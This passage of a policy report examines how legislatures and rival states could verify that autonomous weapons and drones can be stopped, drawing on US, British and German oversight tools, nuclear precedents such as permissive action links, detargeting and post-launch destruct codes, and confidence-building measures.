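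Mines are exempt, as are supervised defences that shoot down incoming missiles, such as the Phalanx gun. A weapon that nobody continuously monitors is also exempt if the secretary has reviewed it and found it safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives. That may be a sensible test of the weapon as a whole, but the exemption would also free it from the duty to have a means of deactivation, and people are least likely to stop a weapon in time when nobody is watching it.

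This exemption would nevertheless give members an unusually good opportunity. The secretary would have to notify the defence committees of the intended use, and any one of them could object within 30 days. A committee could refuse to let the 30 days pass quietly until it had seen the results of stop tests. (In 1983, the Supreme Court ruled that Congress can't veto executive decisions without passing a law, so an administration might challenge the objection.)

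The repository in the Senate text would be the first of these channels designed to record failures. A House Armed Services subcommittee draft contains a similar programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. But a legislator who reads that stop orders failed twelve times can't tell whether that was out of 40 or 12,000, so the services would also have to record the orders that worked. Operators might also not report near misses if a report could damage their careers. US civil aviation has dealt with this problem since 1976 by letting pilots report errors confidentially to NASA, which doesn't regulate them.

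None of this is law yet. The House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July 2026, with most Democrats voting against it because of the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). A week earlier, the Senate had failed to take up its own bill, which got 50 votes to 46 but needed 60 (LegiScan, 2026, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) was still comparing the House's bill with the Senate committee's, and no final act appears to have followed by early December. Congress has passed a defence authorization act every year for more than six decades, so some version is likely to pass, though perhaps without these sections.

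The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the services' scattered drone programmes together by October 2027. A new command of this kind needs a law, which should give Congress a chance to set conditions. A committee could ask for stop-test figures in return for the law, but the Pentagon might be able to manage without it for some time. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November saying that if Congress doesn't legislate, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary".

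### The Pentagon's testers

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because members doubted the results they got from the services that bought the weapons. The Senate has to confirm the director, who reports directly to the defence secretary. The office approves test plans for major weapons, watches trials and sends Congress an annual report. It also sends a separate assessment before a major programme goes into full production.

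Among the regular American channels, the testing office's annual report is the most likely to include a count of failed stops. A legislator could ask the office's director how many stop orders the testers sent, how many of those they sent under jamming, and who chose when to send them. The public may see less, because starting with its report for fiscal year 2021, the office also produced a restricted edition with details about weaknesses that the public edition left out. Smaller and cheaper weapons, including many drones, may get no separate assessment.

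In December 2024, the Pentagon issued Manual 5000.101 on the operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems. Legislators can compare a test plan against its standards, but the manual contains no test results, and the tests still need people to carry them out.

In May 2025, Hegseth ordered the office to shrink from 94 staff to 46 and to end its contractor support. He said that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cuts would save more than $300 million a year. The Arms Control Association says that the Pentagon's 2027 request would cut the office's budget by two-thirds. The Coons–Reed bill would make this smaller office responsible for every covered autonomous weapon, however the Pentagon bought it.

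As a result, the testers will probably depend more on data from the services and manufacturers, which is the problem Congress set up the office to solve. When the office was larger, a member could be mildly reassured by a report without complaints about a weapon's stop mechanism, but now such a report may mean that nobody checked the mechanism. The director could clear this up by saying how many of the stop tests his own staff attended.

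### Congress's auditors

The Government Accountability Office (GAO) works for Congress and has a legal right to see most of the Pentagon's records, but it doesn't run weapons trials. Much of its work on military AI has been about management, such as its June 2023 finding that the Pentagon had no department-wide guidance for buying AI. Fixing that problem would not ensure that the Pentagon's drones can be switched off.

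The audit of American mines in the 1991 Gulf War is a better model, because the auditors compared the Pentagon's claims with what clearance workers had found. In a similar audit of stop orders, auditors would compare a year's logs from a few units with the reliability the Pentagon had claimed, and ask about every order with no recorded outcome. If the units hadn't kept logs, the auditors could report that, and Congress would at least know that no field data supported the claimed figure.

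Audits can take too long. The GAO published its findings on the Gulf War mines in 2002, eleven years after the war, while a drone's software may be replaced in less than three months. Auditors also tend to review what committees ask them to, and standing instructions can end. For instance, the Senate's 2027 bill would repeal a requirement for the GAO to review missile defence programmes.

### Britain and Germany

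The British Parliament has no counterpart to section 1066. Its most thorough look at the subject is *Proceed with Caution*, which a House of Lords committee published in December 2023. The committee wanted the government to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons and to ensure human control throughout a weapon's life. It also warned ministers against using secrecy to avoid accountability.

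In its February 2024 reply, the government declined to adopt a definition of autonomous weapons, partly because it thought a narrow one would soon be out of date. Definitions in this field do become outdated, but a ministry that hasn't decided what counts as an autonomous weapon can't list them for Parliament, and without a list members don't know which stop mechanisms to ask about. The Lords had set up the committee for a single inquiry, so it no longer existed when the reply arrived.

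The ministry published its rules for AI, Joint Service Publication 936, in November 2024. JSP 936 requires parts of the ministry to name senior officers responsible for AI, and project teams to assess risks, test their systems and keep records. A member of Parliament can use these requirements to work out whom to call as a witness and which documents should exist. But JSP 936 is an internal instruction, so it gives Parliament no right to see those documents. A minister could also report full compliance without knowing how often a drone had failed to stop.

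British members can also put written questions to ministers, and the answers sometimes include figures. A written answer in 2003 gave a 2% failure rate for the M85 bomblet. That figure accurately described the acceptance tests but was a poor guide to what clearance teams later found in Lebanon. A member asking about stop orders would do well to ask in the same question how many trials any figure is based on and under what conditions they were run. Ministers can refuse to answer on grounds of national security, and often do when a question concerns a weapon's performance.

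German legislators have stronger tools. Under the constitution, a quarter of the members of the Bundestag's defence committee can force an inquiry with powers to summon witnesses and obtain documents, so an opposition party with enough seats does not need the government's agreement. The committee used these powers in 2013 to investigate the Euro Hawk, a surveillance drone on which the defence ministry had spent hundreds of millions of euros before giving up on getting it certified to fly in ordinary airspace.

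The second tool is the budget committee's approval, which every defence contract worth more than €25 million needs. Committee members could ask for stop-test results before the ministry buys a drone, when a bad result can still change the decision. Later software updates rarely cost that much, so most wouldn't need approval. Members who approve dozens of contracts in a session may also not have time to read a test report.

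### How much has to stay secret

Ministries have good reasons to keep some test results secret, such as the strength of jamming at which stop orders fail. But officials sometimes also classify the number of trials and failures, because those numbers are in the same report or because the failures are embarrassing.

The usual compromise is a classified annex, which lets a ministry tell members almost everything, but members can't repeat any of it. In March 2013, Senator Ron Wyden asked the American intelligence chief, James Clapper, in a public hearing whether the National Security Agency collected data on millions of Americans. Clapper said it did not, at least not wittingly. Wyden knew from classified briefings that this was wrong, but he couldn't say so, and the public found out only when Edward Snowden leaked documents three months later. A senator who had read in an annex that a drone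 ignored one stop order in ten would be similarly unable to contradict an official who praised its off switch on television.

Access also depends on the ministry choosing to give it. After a British official leaked the details of thousands of Afghans who had asked to move to Britain, the government obtained a court order in 2023 that kept the existence of the leak secret for almost two years. During that time it didn't tell the Intelligence and Security Committee, even though the committee's members are cleared to see secret material. Legislators can't use a right to read documents they don't know exist, so a fixed duty to report every waiver or failed stop is better than a general promise to keep them informed.

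Cleared technical staff would help legislators judge the evidence. Since 2021, each American senator has been allowed one personal aide with a clearance for the most sensitive material, but that aide may be a lawyer who covers all of foreign policy. Two or three engineers working for a committee could do more, such as reading the raw test logs, noticing that all the trials took place on a flat range and attending the next series themselves. They would cost very little compared with the weapons. Apart from leaks, the main risk is that after a few years they would come to share the ministry's views, since they would spend much of their time with its engineers and might want to work there later.

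Independent testers can provide evidence that a committee's staff can't, because they can send the stop orders themselves. The American test office is the obvious candidate if Congress restores its staff, but its independence is limited, since Hegseth was able to halve its staff with a memo. Congress could make such cuts harder by setting a minimum number of staff in law. It could also pay an outside laboratory to repeat a small share of the tests and report to both the committees and the Pentagon.

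A public summary would let everyone else see the result. It could give the main figures from the year's test reports for each weapon, or for each class of weapon if the weapon itself is secret. It could also say how many tests someone outside the programme ran or watched, and whether the stop software has changed since the last summary. Publishing a very bad result might encourage an enemy to try jamming the weapon. The ministry would also be tempted to publish good results and classify bad ones. Congress or Parliament could reduce that temptation by fixing the format in advance and requiring the ministry to mark any figure it withholds and send that figure to the committee. The committee's engineers could then check the summary against the secret logs and say publicly whether they match, without revealing anything else from the logs.

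## What happened when nuclear powers described their control devices to rivals

Unlike a legislature, a rival state can't withhold a ministry's funding until it answers questions, so it has to rely on what the ministry volunteers. Nuclear powers have disclosed a little about how they restrain their weapons since 1962, and in a few cases it is possible to compare what they disclosed with what the other side did next. The evidence is limited because, although the speeches and agreements are public, most of the files that might show whether they changed anyone's mind are not.

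### Coded locks on American weapons

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The American physicist Frankel (1990) explains in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* that the locks separate possession of a weapon from permission to use it.

A PAL keeps a bomb locked unless a code reaches it, so an enemy who cuts the owner's communications leaves the bomb safe. Cutting communications with a drone would instead block the order to stop, and the drone would go on attacking. A state can therefore discuss a PAL in public more easily than an off switch, since an enemy who knows about the lock learns only that he should try to cut communications, which he would be doing anyway.

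The Americans built the locks mainly because of their allies. Around 1960, some NATO aircraft in Europe stood ready to take off with American nuclear bombs on board. At one German airfield, the physicist Harold Agnew asked the lone 18-year-old American sentry what he would do if the pilot took off without permission. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot, and Agnew told him to shoot the bomb instead. A congressional subcommittee that toured NATO bases recommended electronic devices to improve custody and command of the weapons, according to a declassified hearing transcript from the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

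President Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962. National Security Action Memorandum No. 160, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (in *The President and the Bomb*), describes the crash programme that his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, outlined for weapons in Europe. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin (2004) writes that the locks should keep out enemy countries, terrorists and rogue American troops, among others, but that the original motive was concern about allies.

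On 19 December 1962, two months after the Cuban missile crisis, the Pentagon's general counsel, John McNaughton, described the locks in a speech at an arms control symposium in Ann Arbor, Michigan. He presented them as one of the steps the United States had taken on its own to make accidental war less likely. He disclosed that the locks existed and roughly what they did, but not how to build one. By some accounts, American scientists also raised the subject with Soviet colleagues at unofficial meetings.

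The United States wanted the Soviet Union to know about the locks on American nuclear weapons because it might copy them, and a Soviet missile fired by a rogue officer would kill Americans. The locks were also relevant to an old Soviet fear that West German forces would get control of the American weapons on their soil.

Moscow had no way to inspect a lock, but it had some reason to believe McNaughton. Congress had debated the devices and allied soldiers worked beside the weapons every day, so a complete fabrication would probably have come out. Even if Soviet officials believed the locks existed, they would not have known from that which weapons had them. Frankel points out that in 1990 the thousands of nuclear weapons on American naval vessels still had no PALs and depended on human procedures.

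A working lock can also be useless if its code is obvious. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had kept the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles set to eight zeros until 1977. The Air Force later told Congress that it had never used such a code. If Blair was right, a Soviet inspector could have examined a real lock, seen it work and wrongly concluded that it secured the missile.

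The Soviet Union later fitted its missiles with blocking devices controlled by the General Staff in Moscow. In the Accidents Agreement of 1971, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to maintain and improve their arrangements against accidental or unauthorised use. McNaughton's speech may have contributed to both steps, but the Soviet leadership had its own reasons for taking them. Blair (2014) writes that delegating launch authority in advance was anathema in a political culture of centralised control. In September 1962, before the speech, the Soviet defence minister considered letting his commander in Cuba use tactical nuclear weapons against an invasion if contact with Moscow failed. He declined to sign the order, and the warheads were stored separately from the missiles, so Soviet custody arrangements were already doing much of what a PAL does.

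Blair also observes that the Soviets followed the American lead in adopting launch on warning, the policy of firing when sensors indicate incoming missiles. So even if Moscow was learning from American practice, it picked up a risky policy as well as safe ones.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) treats PALs as a precedent for making a competitor's AI safer, and argues that earlier contact between experts can make later cooperation possible. RAND warns that technical help might also advance Chinese AI, and suggests that discussing incident reporting and risk-management procedures may be safer. American officials seem to have made a similar judgement about PALs in the early 1990s, when Chinese scientists reportedly asked for help with them. The Clinton administration refused because the details would have revealed too much about American warheads.

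### Pakistan and the fear of a hidden switch

After the attacks of September 2001, American officials worried that extremists might seize one of Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The two countries were partners against al-Qaeda, but many Pakistani officers thought the United States might try to seize or disable the arsenal. In nuclear matters, they therefore saw the United States almost as an adversary.

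The New York Times reported in November 2007 that the United States had secretly spent almost $100 million helping Pakistan secure its weapons and nuclear material. The aid included training, helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detection equipment, but not permissive action links (PALs). Some American nuclear experts wanted to offer PALs, but other officials feared that Pakistan would learn too much about American weapons from them. Lawyers also saw obstacles, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty bars the United States from helping other countries make nuclear weapons.

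The Pakistanis also objected, because they suspected that any American device inside a warhead might contain a secret "kill switch". Accounts differ on whether the United States withheld the locks or Pakistan turned them down. Both may be true, since neither side had much reason to pursue the issue.

The suspicion was reasonable even if no American ever planned such a switch. A PAL sits close to the firing circuit, and the buyer would have to trust the maker about every component. The United States had already withheld F-16 fighters that Pakistan had paid for, after cutting off military aid in 1990 over Pakistan's nuclear programme. Night-vision goggles carry no comparable risk, because the worst the supplier can do is stop sending spares.

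States accept ideas for control devices more easily than the devices themselves. In the 1970s, American scientists helped France through "negative guidance", in which French scientists described their designs and the Americans told them when they were on the wrong track. The Americans handed over no blueprints, and France had little reason to suspect a hidden switch in equipment that its own engineers had designed and built. Pakistani officials have said that Pakistan also developed its own code locks. Lieutenant General Khalid Kidwai, who ran the organisation in charge of the arsenal, told foreign audiences about its safeguards, which included the codes and a rule that no one person could act alone.

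Outsiders could check very little of this. Pakistan would not show Americans where the weapons were, and American officials had trouble confirming how it used some of the aid. They often said publicly that they were confident in Pakistan's safeguards, but they would have had a diplomatic reason to say so even if they had doubts.

The aid did not end the mistrust. After American commandos killed Osama bin Laden in Abbottabad, Pakistan, in May 2011, Pakistan grew more worried about a raid on its arsenal. That December, The Atlantic reported that Pakistan had begun moving nuclear weapons in ordinary-looking vans on public roads, with little protection, so that American intelligence would lose track of them. Pakistani officials rejected the report. If it was accurate, Pakistan was making its weapons easier to steal in order to hide them from the United States, which was paying to help protect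 them.

### Missiles without targets

On 14 January 1994, Presidents Bill Clinton and Boris Yeltsin announced in Moscow that they would stop aiming their strategic nuclear missiles at each other's countries. According to *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 1994), they ordered that this "detargeting" be done by 30 May. The two countries would then no longer operate their nuclear forces, day to day, "in a manner that presumes they are adversaries".

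The pledge was part of a much wider political declaration. A briefer quoted by the White House (1994) that day mentioned it alongside Russia's interest in the Partnership for Peace, NATO's new programme for cooperating with former enemies.

The American armed forces removed the target data from some missiles. Others could not run without a target, so crews aimed them at the open ocean. In September, four months after the deadline, the presidents' *Joint Statement on Strategic Stability and Nuclear Security* (U.S. Government Publishing Office, 1994) used oddly cautious wording, referring to "important steps" towards detargeting.

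Crews could reverse the change in seconds or, at most, minutes by reloading the old targets, which were still on file. The pledge was also impossible to check. Satellites can't see a target, because it is a set of numbers in a missile's computer. An inspector who read the numbers would learn part of the other side's war plan, and the crew could change them as soon as he left.

*Nukes Without Targets* (1994), a Moscow Times commentary in favour of the agreement, acknowledges that some observers called it purely symbolic and "totally unverifiable". It replies that the agreement had far-reaching implications for strategic thinking and planning in Washington and Moscow, and for other nuclear powers. Defenders also made the more practical argument that an American missile launched by accident would now fall into the sea.

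That argument was weaker for Russian missiles. Blair warned that a missile launched without target data would switch back to its wartime target. He also told the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States, which Congress had set up, that Russian forces had become more prone to accidental, unauthorised or mistaken launch since the end of the Cold War. In February 1997, the institute that had designed the command system for Russia's missiles went on strike for a day over unpaid wages. Three days later, the defence minister said that a lack of money might soon make the missiles uncontrollable, though Blair acknowledged that the minister may have said this partly to get a bigger budget.

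The pledge also did not remove the danger of a mistaken retaliation. On 25 January 1995, almost eight months after the deadline, Russian radar detected a scientific rocket rising from the Norwegian coast, and officials had minutes to decide whether it was an attack. In *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997) use the incident to describe how such an alarm could end in catastrophe. They wanted both countries to stop keeping missiles constantly ready to fire.

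An earlier measure had been more visible than detargeting and slower to reverse. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush took 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert, and crews would have had to visit each silo to reverse the order. About a week later, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union was taking some 500 of its own missiles off alert. Disarmament was popular in both capitals that autumn, so Bush's order wasn't the only reason, but Gorbachev was openly responding to it. No comparably concrete Russian response to detargeting is on record.

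The clearest effect of the 1994 pledge was on American voters. Clinton repeatedly told audiences that no Russian missiles were pointed at their children. Some members of Congress wanted more than his word. The Federation of American Scientists' *Mutual Detargeting* includes a section of a defence authorisation measure on presidential certifications about Russian detargeting. But a president could certify only what the intelligence agencies could find out, and they couldn't read the missiles' computers.

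Russia made similar detargeting agreements with Britain and China in 1994, and Clinton and Jiang Zemin made one in 1998. In May 1997, Yeltsin surprised NATO leaders in Paris by announcing that he would remove the warheads from missiles aimed at their countries. The Arms Control Association recounts in *Yeltsin Offers (Confusing) Detargeting' Pledge* that his aides quickly explained he meant only that Russia would stop targeting those countries. They may have corrected him quickly because removing warheads takes time and inspectors can check it.

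On 3 January 2022, the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France jointly reaffirmed that none of their nuclear weapons were targeted at one another or at any other state. Russia invaded Ukraine the following month, and within days President Putin ordered its nuclear forces onto higher alert. Russia had given up nothing by signing the January statement, and its rivals got no useful warning from it.

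### Destroying a missile after launch

PALs and detargeting apply before launch, but Frankel also wanted a stop order that would work afterwards, which he called a "destructive action link". He argued that the United States had already promised something like it. Article 2 of the 1971 Accidents Agreement requires a country whose nuclear weapon is involved in an accident to immediately make every effort "to render harmless or destroy such weapon". Nearly twenty years later, the United States still could not destroy one of its own nuclear missiles in flight.

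Frankel searched the archives of the Air Force and several defence contractors, and asked former senior officials, but found no official study of the idea. Many American arms control negotiators either did not remember the clause or had paid it little attention. The phrase "every effort" does not strictly require a government to build anything in advance, and Moscow does not seem to have pressed the point. A promise to deactivate military AI could have the same weakness, because a state can be bound by such a promise for decades without having the equipment to carry it out.

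In Frankel's scheme, satellites or radar would detect the launch and alert a control centre. Only someone with authority to order a launch could decide that this one was unauthorised. The centre would then send a destruct code by satellite and tell the threatened country where and when to watch for the missile's destruction. Frankel calculated that 12 watts would be enough to broadcast 50 different 32-bit codes, six times each, in ten minutes, even from a satellite in geosynchronous orbit, 42,000 kilometres from the centre of the Earth.

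Time is a bigger constraint. In *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*, Allen and Levin (2024) estimate that a land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly from the United States to Russia, and a submarine-launched one about 15. Suppose detection takes one minute, Frankel's broadcast takes ten, and hot gas around the warhead blocks radio for the last minute. The president then has 18 minutes to decide whether to disable the land-based missile, but only three for the submarine-launched one. A one-minute broadcast would add nine minutes in each case. It would need about 120 watts, which is still modest, because the required power in Frankel's formula rises with the number of bits sent per second.

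The hardest part of the design was convincing the other side that the warhead was no longer a threat. The cheapest method would be to disarm it by radio, but Frankel rejected relying on this alone. The target country would still see the missile coming, with only a telephone call to assure it that the warhead was disarmed, and might well launch its own missiles before impact. An ordinary explosive could break up the warhead where radar would see it, but a cheating state could stage an explosion that left the warhead intact and on course. Frankel therefore considered setting off the warhead itself in space at very low power, because satellite detectors would pick up the X-rays and an observer could be sure that the weapon was gone.

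For cruise missiles, which fly for hours, he suggested a less drastic solution. The missile would disarm itself, turn towards an ocean or the North Pole, climb to where it was easier to see and switch on a beacon. A drone could do much the same after a stop order, and a neighbouring state would find the turn and climb more convincing than a message that the warhead was safe.

The American armed forces objected to such systems for another reason, the familiar fear that adversaries would target an off switch. Allen and Levin quote General Thomas Power, an early head of Strategic Air Command, who warned that people with inside knowledge could use a recall device to "dud" the weapons. They also cite the writer Eric Schlosser, who says the command would not put the destruct charges from its test missiles on operational ones, in case the Soviets found a way to set them all off in flight.

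Frankel replied that the destruct code would be a random number, so an enemy who intercepted an old one would learn nothing about the next. If a missile allowed 100 attempts at its 32-bit code before locking out further ones, a guesser would have about one chance in 43 million of destroying it. Even against 1,000 missiles with different codes, the chance of destroying any of them would be only about one in 43,000.

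Frankel worried more about spies stealing a destruct code than about someone guessing it. He proposed splitting each code among several centres so that, for example, any three out of five could assemble it. A spy would then need to get into three centres, while the owner could lose two and still stop the missile. But McGeorge Bundy, who had been Kennedy's national security adviser, told Frankel that a president would want to hear that there was no risk at all. Frankel's final safeguard was a "disable code" that would permanently switch off a missile's destruct system once leaders had irrevocably decided to attack, so that a stolen destruct code would be useless.

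The disable code is a good answer to General Power. A rival loses little if the owner uses it as intended, since a state that has irrevocably decided on nuclear war can no longer reassure anyone. But a nervous commander might send the code too early. Nobody could then turn the destruct system back on remotely, and the rival would have no way of knowing it was off. Frankel suggested keeping the disable codes high in the chain of command even when leaders had delegated authority to launch.

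Frankel also found that the reaction depended on what the device took away from its users. Retired submarine commanders were implacably opposed to permissive action links (PALs), which could stop them from firing. They also disliked post-launch destruction, mainly because it made the weapon more complicated and less reliable, but they somewhat preferred it to PALs if forced to choose. Frankel conceded that a president who could abort missiles in flight might be tempted to "play chicken" with them, though he thought this unrealistic.

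The idea has returned from time to time. Cole reports in *Strategic Weapons* (2001) that former senator Sam Nunn proposed self-destruct devices for the missiles of the United States, Russia and other countries, as a cheaper and more effective protection against accidental or unauthorised launches than missile defence. Allen, a retired Marine general, and Levin, who runs a technology company, want the Pentagon to include an abort system in Sentinel, the replacement for its Minuteman III missiles. They argue that cryptography and secure radio links have improved enormously since the original decision. This is true, but they don't explain how the target country would know that the abort had worked, the problem that led Frankel to consider a nuclear explosion in space.

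As of 2024, the United States reportedly still could not recall or deactivate a nuclear missile after launch. It has therefore had no such device to show a rival, and no one knows how a rival would react to one.

### How AI weapons differ

The nuclear record is an uncertain guide to AI weapons, partly because there are far more AI weapons than warheads. Allen and Levin compare about 1,770 deployed American warheads with the millions of drones in the war in Ukraine, though humans still control many of those drones. A government can keep a register of which warheads have locks, but it may not know which radio is in a drone that a front-line workshop recently rebuilt.

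Nuclear weapons also change slowly. The Minuteman III is about fifty years old, so a truthful description of its controls could stay accurate for years. A description of a drone's off switch would go out of date sooner. In this respect the switch is more like detargeting, which a few keystrokes could undo, than like a lock inside a warhead.

Custody may be the most important difference between nuclear weapons and drones. The American president alone can authorise a nuclear launch, and specialised units guard the warheads. Leaders generally want control over these weapons even when nobody asks them to prove it, because they fear terrorists and their own officers as well as the enemy. McNaughton could describe a device that his government had already bought for its own reasons. A junior officer may have the authority to launch a drone, and may see an automatic shutdown as one more way to lose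 it.

Control over AI weapons is in some ways easier to demonstrate than control over nuclear weapons. No government could rehearse Frankel's whole scheme with a live warhead, but an army can test the recall order hundreds of times on a drone with a dummy warhead. Nuclear rivals have also had hardly any accidental launches by which to judge each other's controls. Drones go astray often, so a country that promises to recall its stray drones may have to do so within months, while its neighbour watches on radar.

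## Could showing the off switch build confidence between rivals?

Rival navies may offer better lessons for drones than nuclear forces do, because warships meet often and their captains may have only minutes to work out what the other side intends. In the 1960s, American and Soviet ships shadowed each other, aimed their guns at each other and sometimes collided. The American destroyer *Walker* scraped against Soviet warships in the Sea of Japan on two consecutive days in May 1967.

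### What earlier measures achieved

The United States and the Soviet Union signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement in May 1972. Captains had to stay clear of the other side's formations, stop aiming guns and missiles at its ships in mock attacks, and use agreed signals to announce what they were about to do. Officers from both navies met every year to review complaints. The agreement didn't require either country to give up weapons, and it didn't need inspectors because captains could see from their own ships whether the other side was following the rules.

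By a commonly quoted estimate, serious incidents fell from more than 100 a year in the late 1960s to about 40 by 1974. The estimate is rough, since a close pass that alarms one captain may not seem worth reporting to another. Calmer relations also explain part of the drop. Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the treaty limiting missile defences at the same summit, and both wanted fewer confrontations at sea.

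The agreement itself probably reduced recklessness, even when relations were bad. Relations became much worse after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, but the navies went on consulting each other, and incidents don't seem to have returned to the level of the 1960s. The agreement couldn't stop a captain who had orders to collide, however. In February 1988, when relations were improving quickly, two Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in a dispute over the right to sail through Soviet territorial waters.

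Thirty-five states agreed in Stockholm in 1986 on stricter rules for land exercises. They had to give 42 days' notice of exercises with at least 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, and to invite observers if at least 17,000 troops took part. A suspicious state could demand an inspection, and the host had to let the inspectors in within 36 hours. American officers carried out the first inspection in August 1987, at a Soviet exercise near Minsk.

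Large exercises became rarer over the next few years, mostly for reasons other than the Stockholm rules. Mikhail Gorbachev was changing Soviet policy at the same time, and in December 1988 he announced a cut of 500,000 troops. A shrinking army that is short of money will hold fewer big exercises with or without such rules. The inspections probably helped in a smaller way, by letting Western officers check some of what Gorbachev promised.

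Confidence-building rules did not help once a government no longer wanted to reassure anyone. In February 2022, Ukraine used the Vienna Document, the successor to the Stockholm rules, to demand that Russia explain its military build-up on Ukraine's border. Russia did not answer and invaded within two weeks.

CNAS observes that results in Asia have been mixed. India and China have several agreements on their disputed border, but these did not prevent the fighting of 2020, when 20 Indian and at least four Chinese soldiers died in a single clash. The soldiers in that clash fought with clubs and stones, however, and both sides generally kept to earlier agreements not to use firearms, which probably saved lives. The United States and China signed agreements on encounters at sea and in the air in 1998 and 2014, but the Pentagon counted more than 180 risky Chinese intercepts of American aircraft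 in the two years to autumn 2023, more than in the previous decade.

A hotline is of little use if one side won't answer it. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, the Chinese military refused a hotline call from the American defence secretary. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) relays two explanations from researchers, that the Chinese military sees such transparency as a disadvantage and that its officers fear being blamed for a mistake or bringing their leaders bad news.

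Written declarations can be incomplete or wrong. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention are supposed to exchange yearly forms about their laboratories, outbreaks and vaccine plants. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*, a 2024 study by Puscas for the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes these submissions as scant and inconsistent. Some governments lack trained staff, though unwillingness is the bigger problem. Others submit wrong information because two agencies failed to communicate, and a harmless error can then look like deceit. Any form about stop mechanisms should therefore be short.

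Confidence-building measures have worked best when both sides feared an accident more than they wanted a fight, and when each could see whether the other was keeping the rules. Two neighbours with armed drones on a tense border will often share that fear. They will find it harder to see whether the rules are being kept, because neither can see the other's stop mechanism until someone uses it.

### What the proposals for military AI contain

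In their 2021 CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre proposed adapting the Incidents at Sea Agreement to AI. Under an "international autonomous incidents agreement", states would agree on how their autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near one another, share information about deployments in disputed areas, and consult through military channels, possibly with a hotline. Outsiders can see how a drone behaves even though they can't read its code. A state could also declare a rule on its own, for example that its autonomous boats will fire only if fired on first.

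A neighbour can learn about an off switch from how the weapons visibly behave, but mainly when that behaviour breaks a promise. If the owner has promised that its drones disarm within six hours of losing contact, and one attacks a radar after eight hours, the neighbour has good reason to think the promise was false.

In the same paper, Horowitz and Scharre suggest marking autonomous systems with paint, lights, flags or radio broadcasts to show how autonomous they are, but acknowledge that nothing forces the owner to mark them truthfully. They add that a signal which observers trust but misunderstand could be at least as dangerous as no signal.

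They also worry that leaders who agree to a ceasefire may be unable to stop an autonomous system from fighting if it has no communication link. They compare this with the Battle of New Orleans in 1815, which two armies fought because news of a peace treaty had not reached them. Yet none of their measures addresses this problem directly. The paper mentions deactivation in an appendix that reproduces the Pentagon's AI principles, but does not suggest that a state should demonstrate it to anyone.

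Testing gets more attention than off switches. Horowitz and Scharre suggest that states publish how they test military AI while keeping technical details secret, much as the United States describes its legal reviews of weapons without releasing them. They warn that a rival that learns to test better may build better weapons. This is a serious drawback for most of a weapon's functions, but not for the off switch, because a state should be glad if better testing makes its rival's drones easier to stop.

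Shoker and colleagues report on a workshop that OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley held about foundation models, which are large AI models that people can adapt to many tasks. Participants favoured hotlines, incident reports and "system cards", documents that set out a model's intended uses, limitations and test results. Outsiders can't easily verify a system card, and a rival may exaggerate or understate what its model can do. Participants therefore also wanted joint red teaming, in which people from several organisations try to expose a system's dangerous capabilities. Joint red teaming would suit stop mechanisms too, though the participants did not discuss them.

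Puscas's *AI and International Security*, published by UNIDIR in 2023, sorted the risks of AI into categories, such as attacks on AI systems and escalation between states, and left possible measures for later. In May 2024 the institute showed a list of measures to delegates from a range of countries, who scored each from 1 to 4 for political acceptability and for expected impact. Sharing good practice in testing and evaluation got 3.5 for acceptability and 3.2 for impact. Military talks about scenarios that might escalate got 3.4 and 3.5. Setting up a new UN expert group scored lower, at 2.5 and 2.7.

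The delegates did not score any measure on deactivation, but someone at the workshop suggested a mechanism for signalling unexpected system behaviour. A neighbouring state would need something similar when a drone ignores a stop order.

In *Lessons from the EU on Confidence-Building Measures around Artificial Intelligence*, Romansky (2025) thinks exchanging information can build confidence even without verification. She suggests an international oversight body that could support outside audits and common ways of testing models, but expects a body offering expertise to come sooner than one with auditors. Her template is the European Union's AI Act, which requires human oversight of high-risk civilian systems but does not cover purely military ones.

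*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, by two researchers at an American national laboratory, goes furthest. It calls for several parties to verify military AI together, after agreeing which model weights (the numbers a model learns in training), code, training data and logs they may inspect. It also proposes research into monitoring the computing power that armed forces use for AI. Such monitoring might help limit what a model can do, but it would reveal almost nothing about whether an off switch works, since a broken receiver uses no computing power.

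| Proposal | What states would exchange | Testing | Deactivation | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS (2021) | Rules of behaviour, information about deployments, test procedures | Yes | Only in an appendix | No |
| Shoker and colleagues | Incident reports, system cards, test methods | Yes | No | Joint red teaming |
| Puscas (2024) | Test practices, military doctrine, steps in legal reviews | Yes | No | Not for AI |
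| Romansky | Good practices and information about risks | Yes | No | No |
| *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* | Agreed access to weights, code, data and logs | Through inspection | No | No |

The UN keeps a list of military confidence-building measures that states have already tried, which Puscas notes includes inviting others to watch demonstrations of new weapons. Her own list for AI has nothing similar, which is a little surprising. Many of the talks on military AI have been about definitions and principles, and perhaps nobody has yet had to decide what a visitor would watch.

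### A modest measure in four steps

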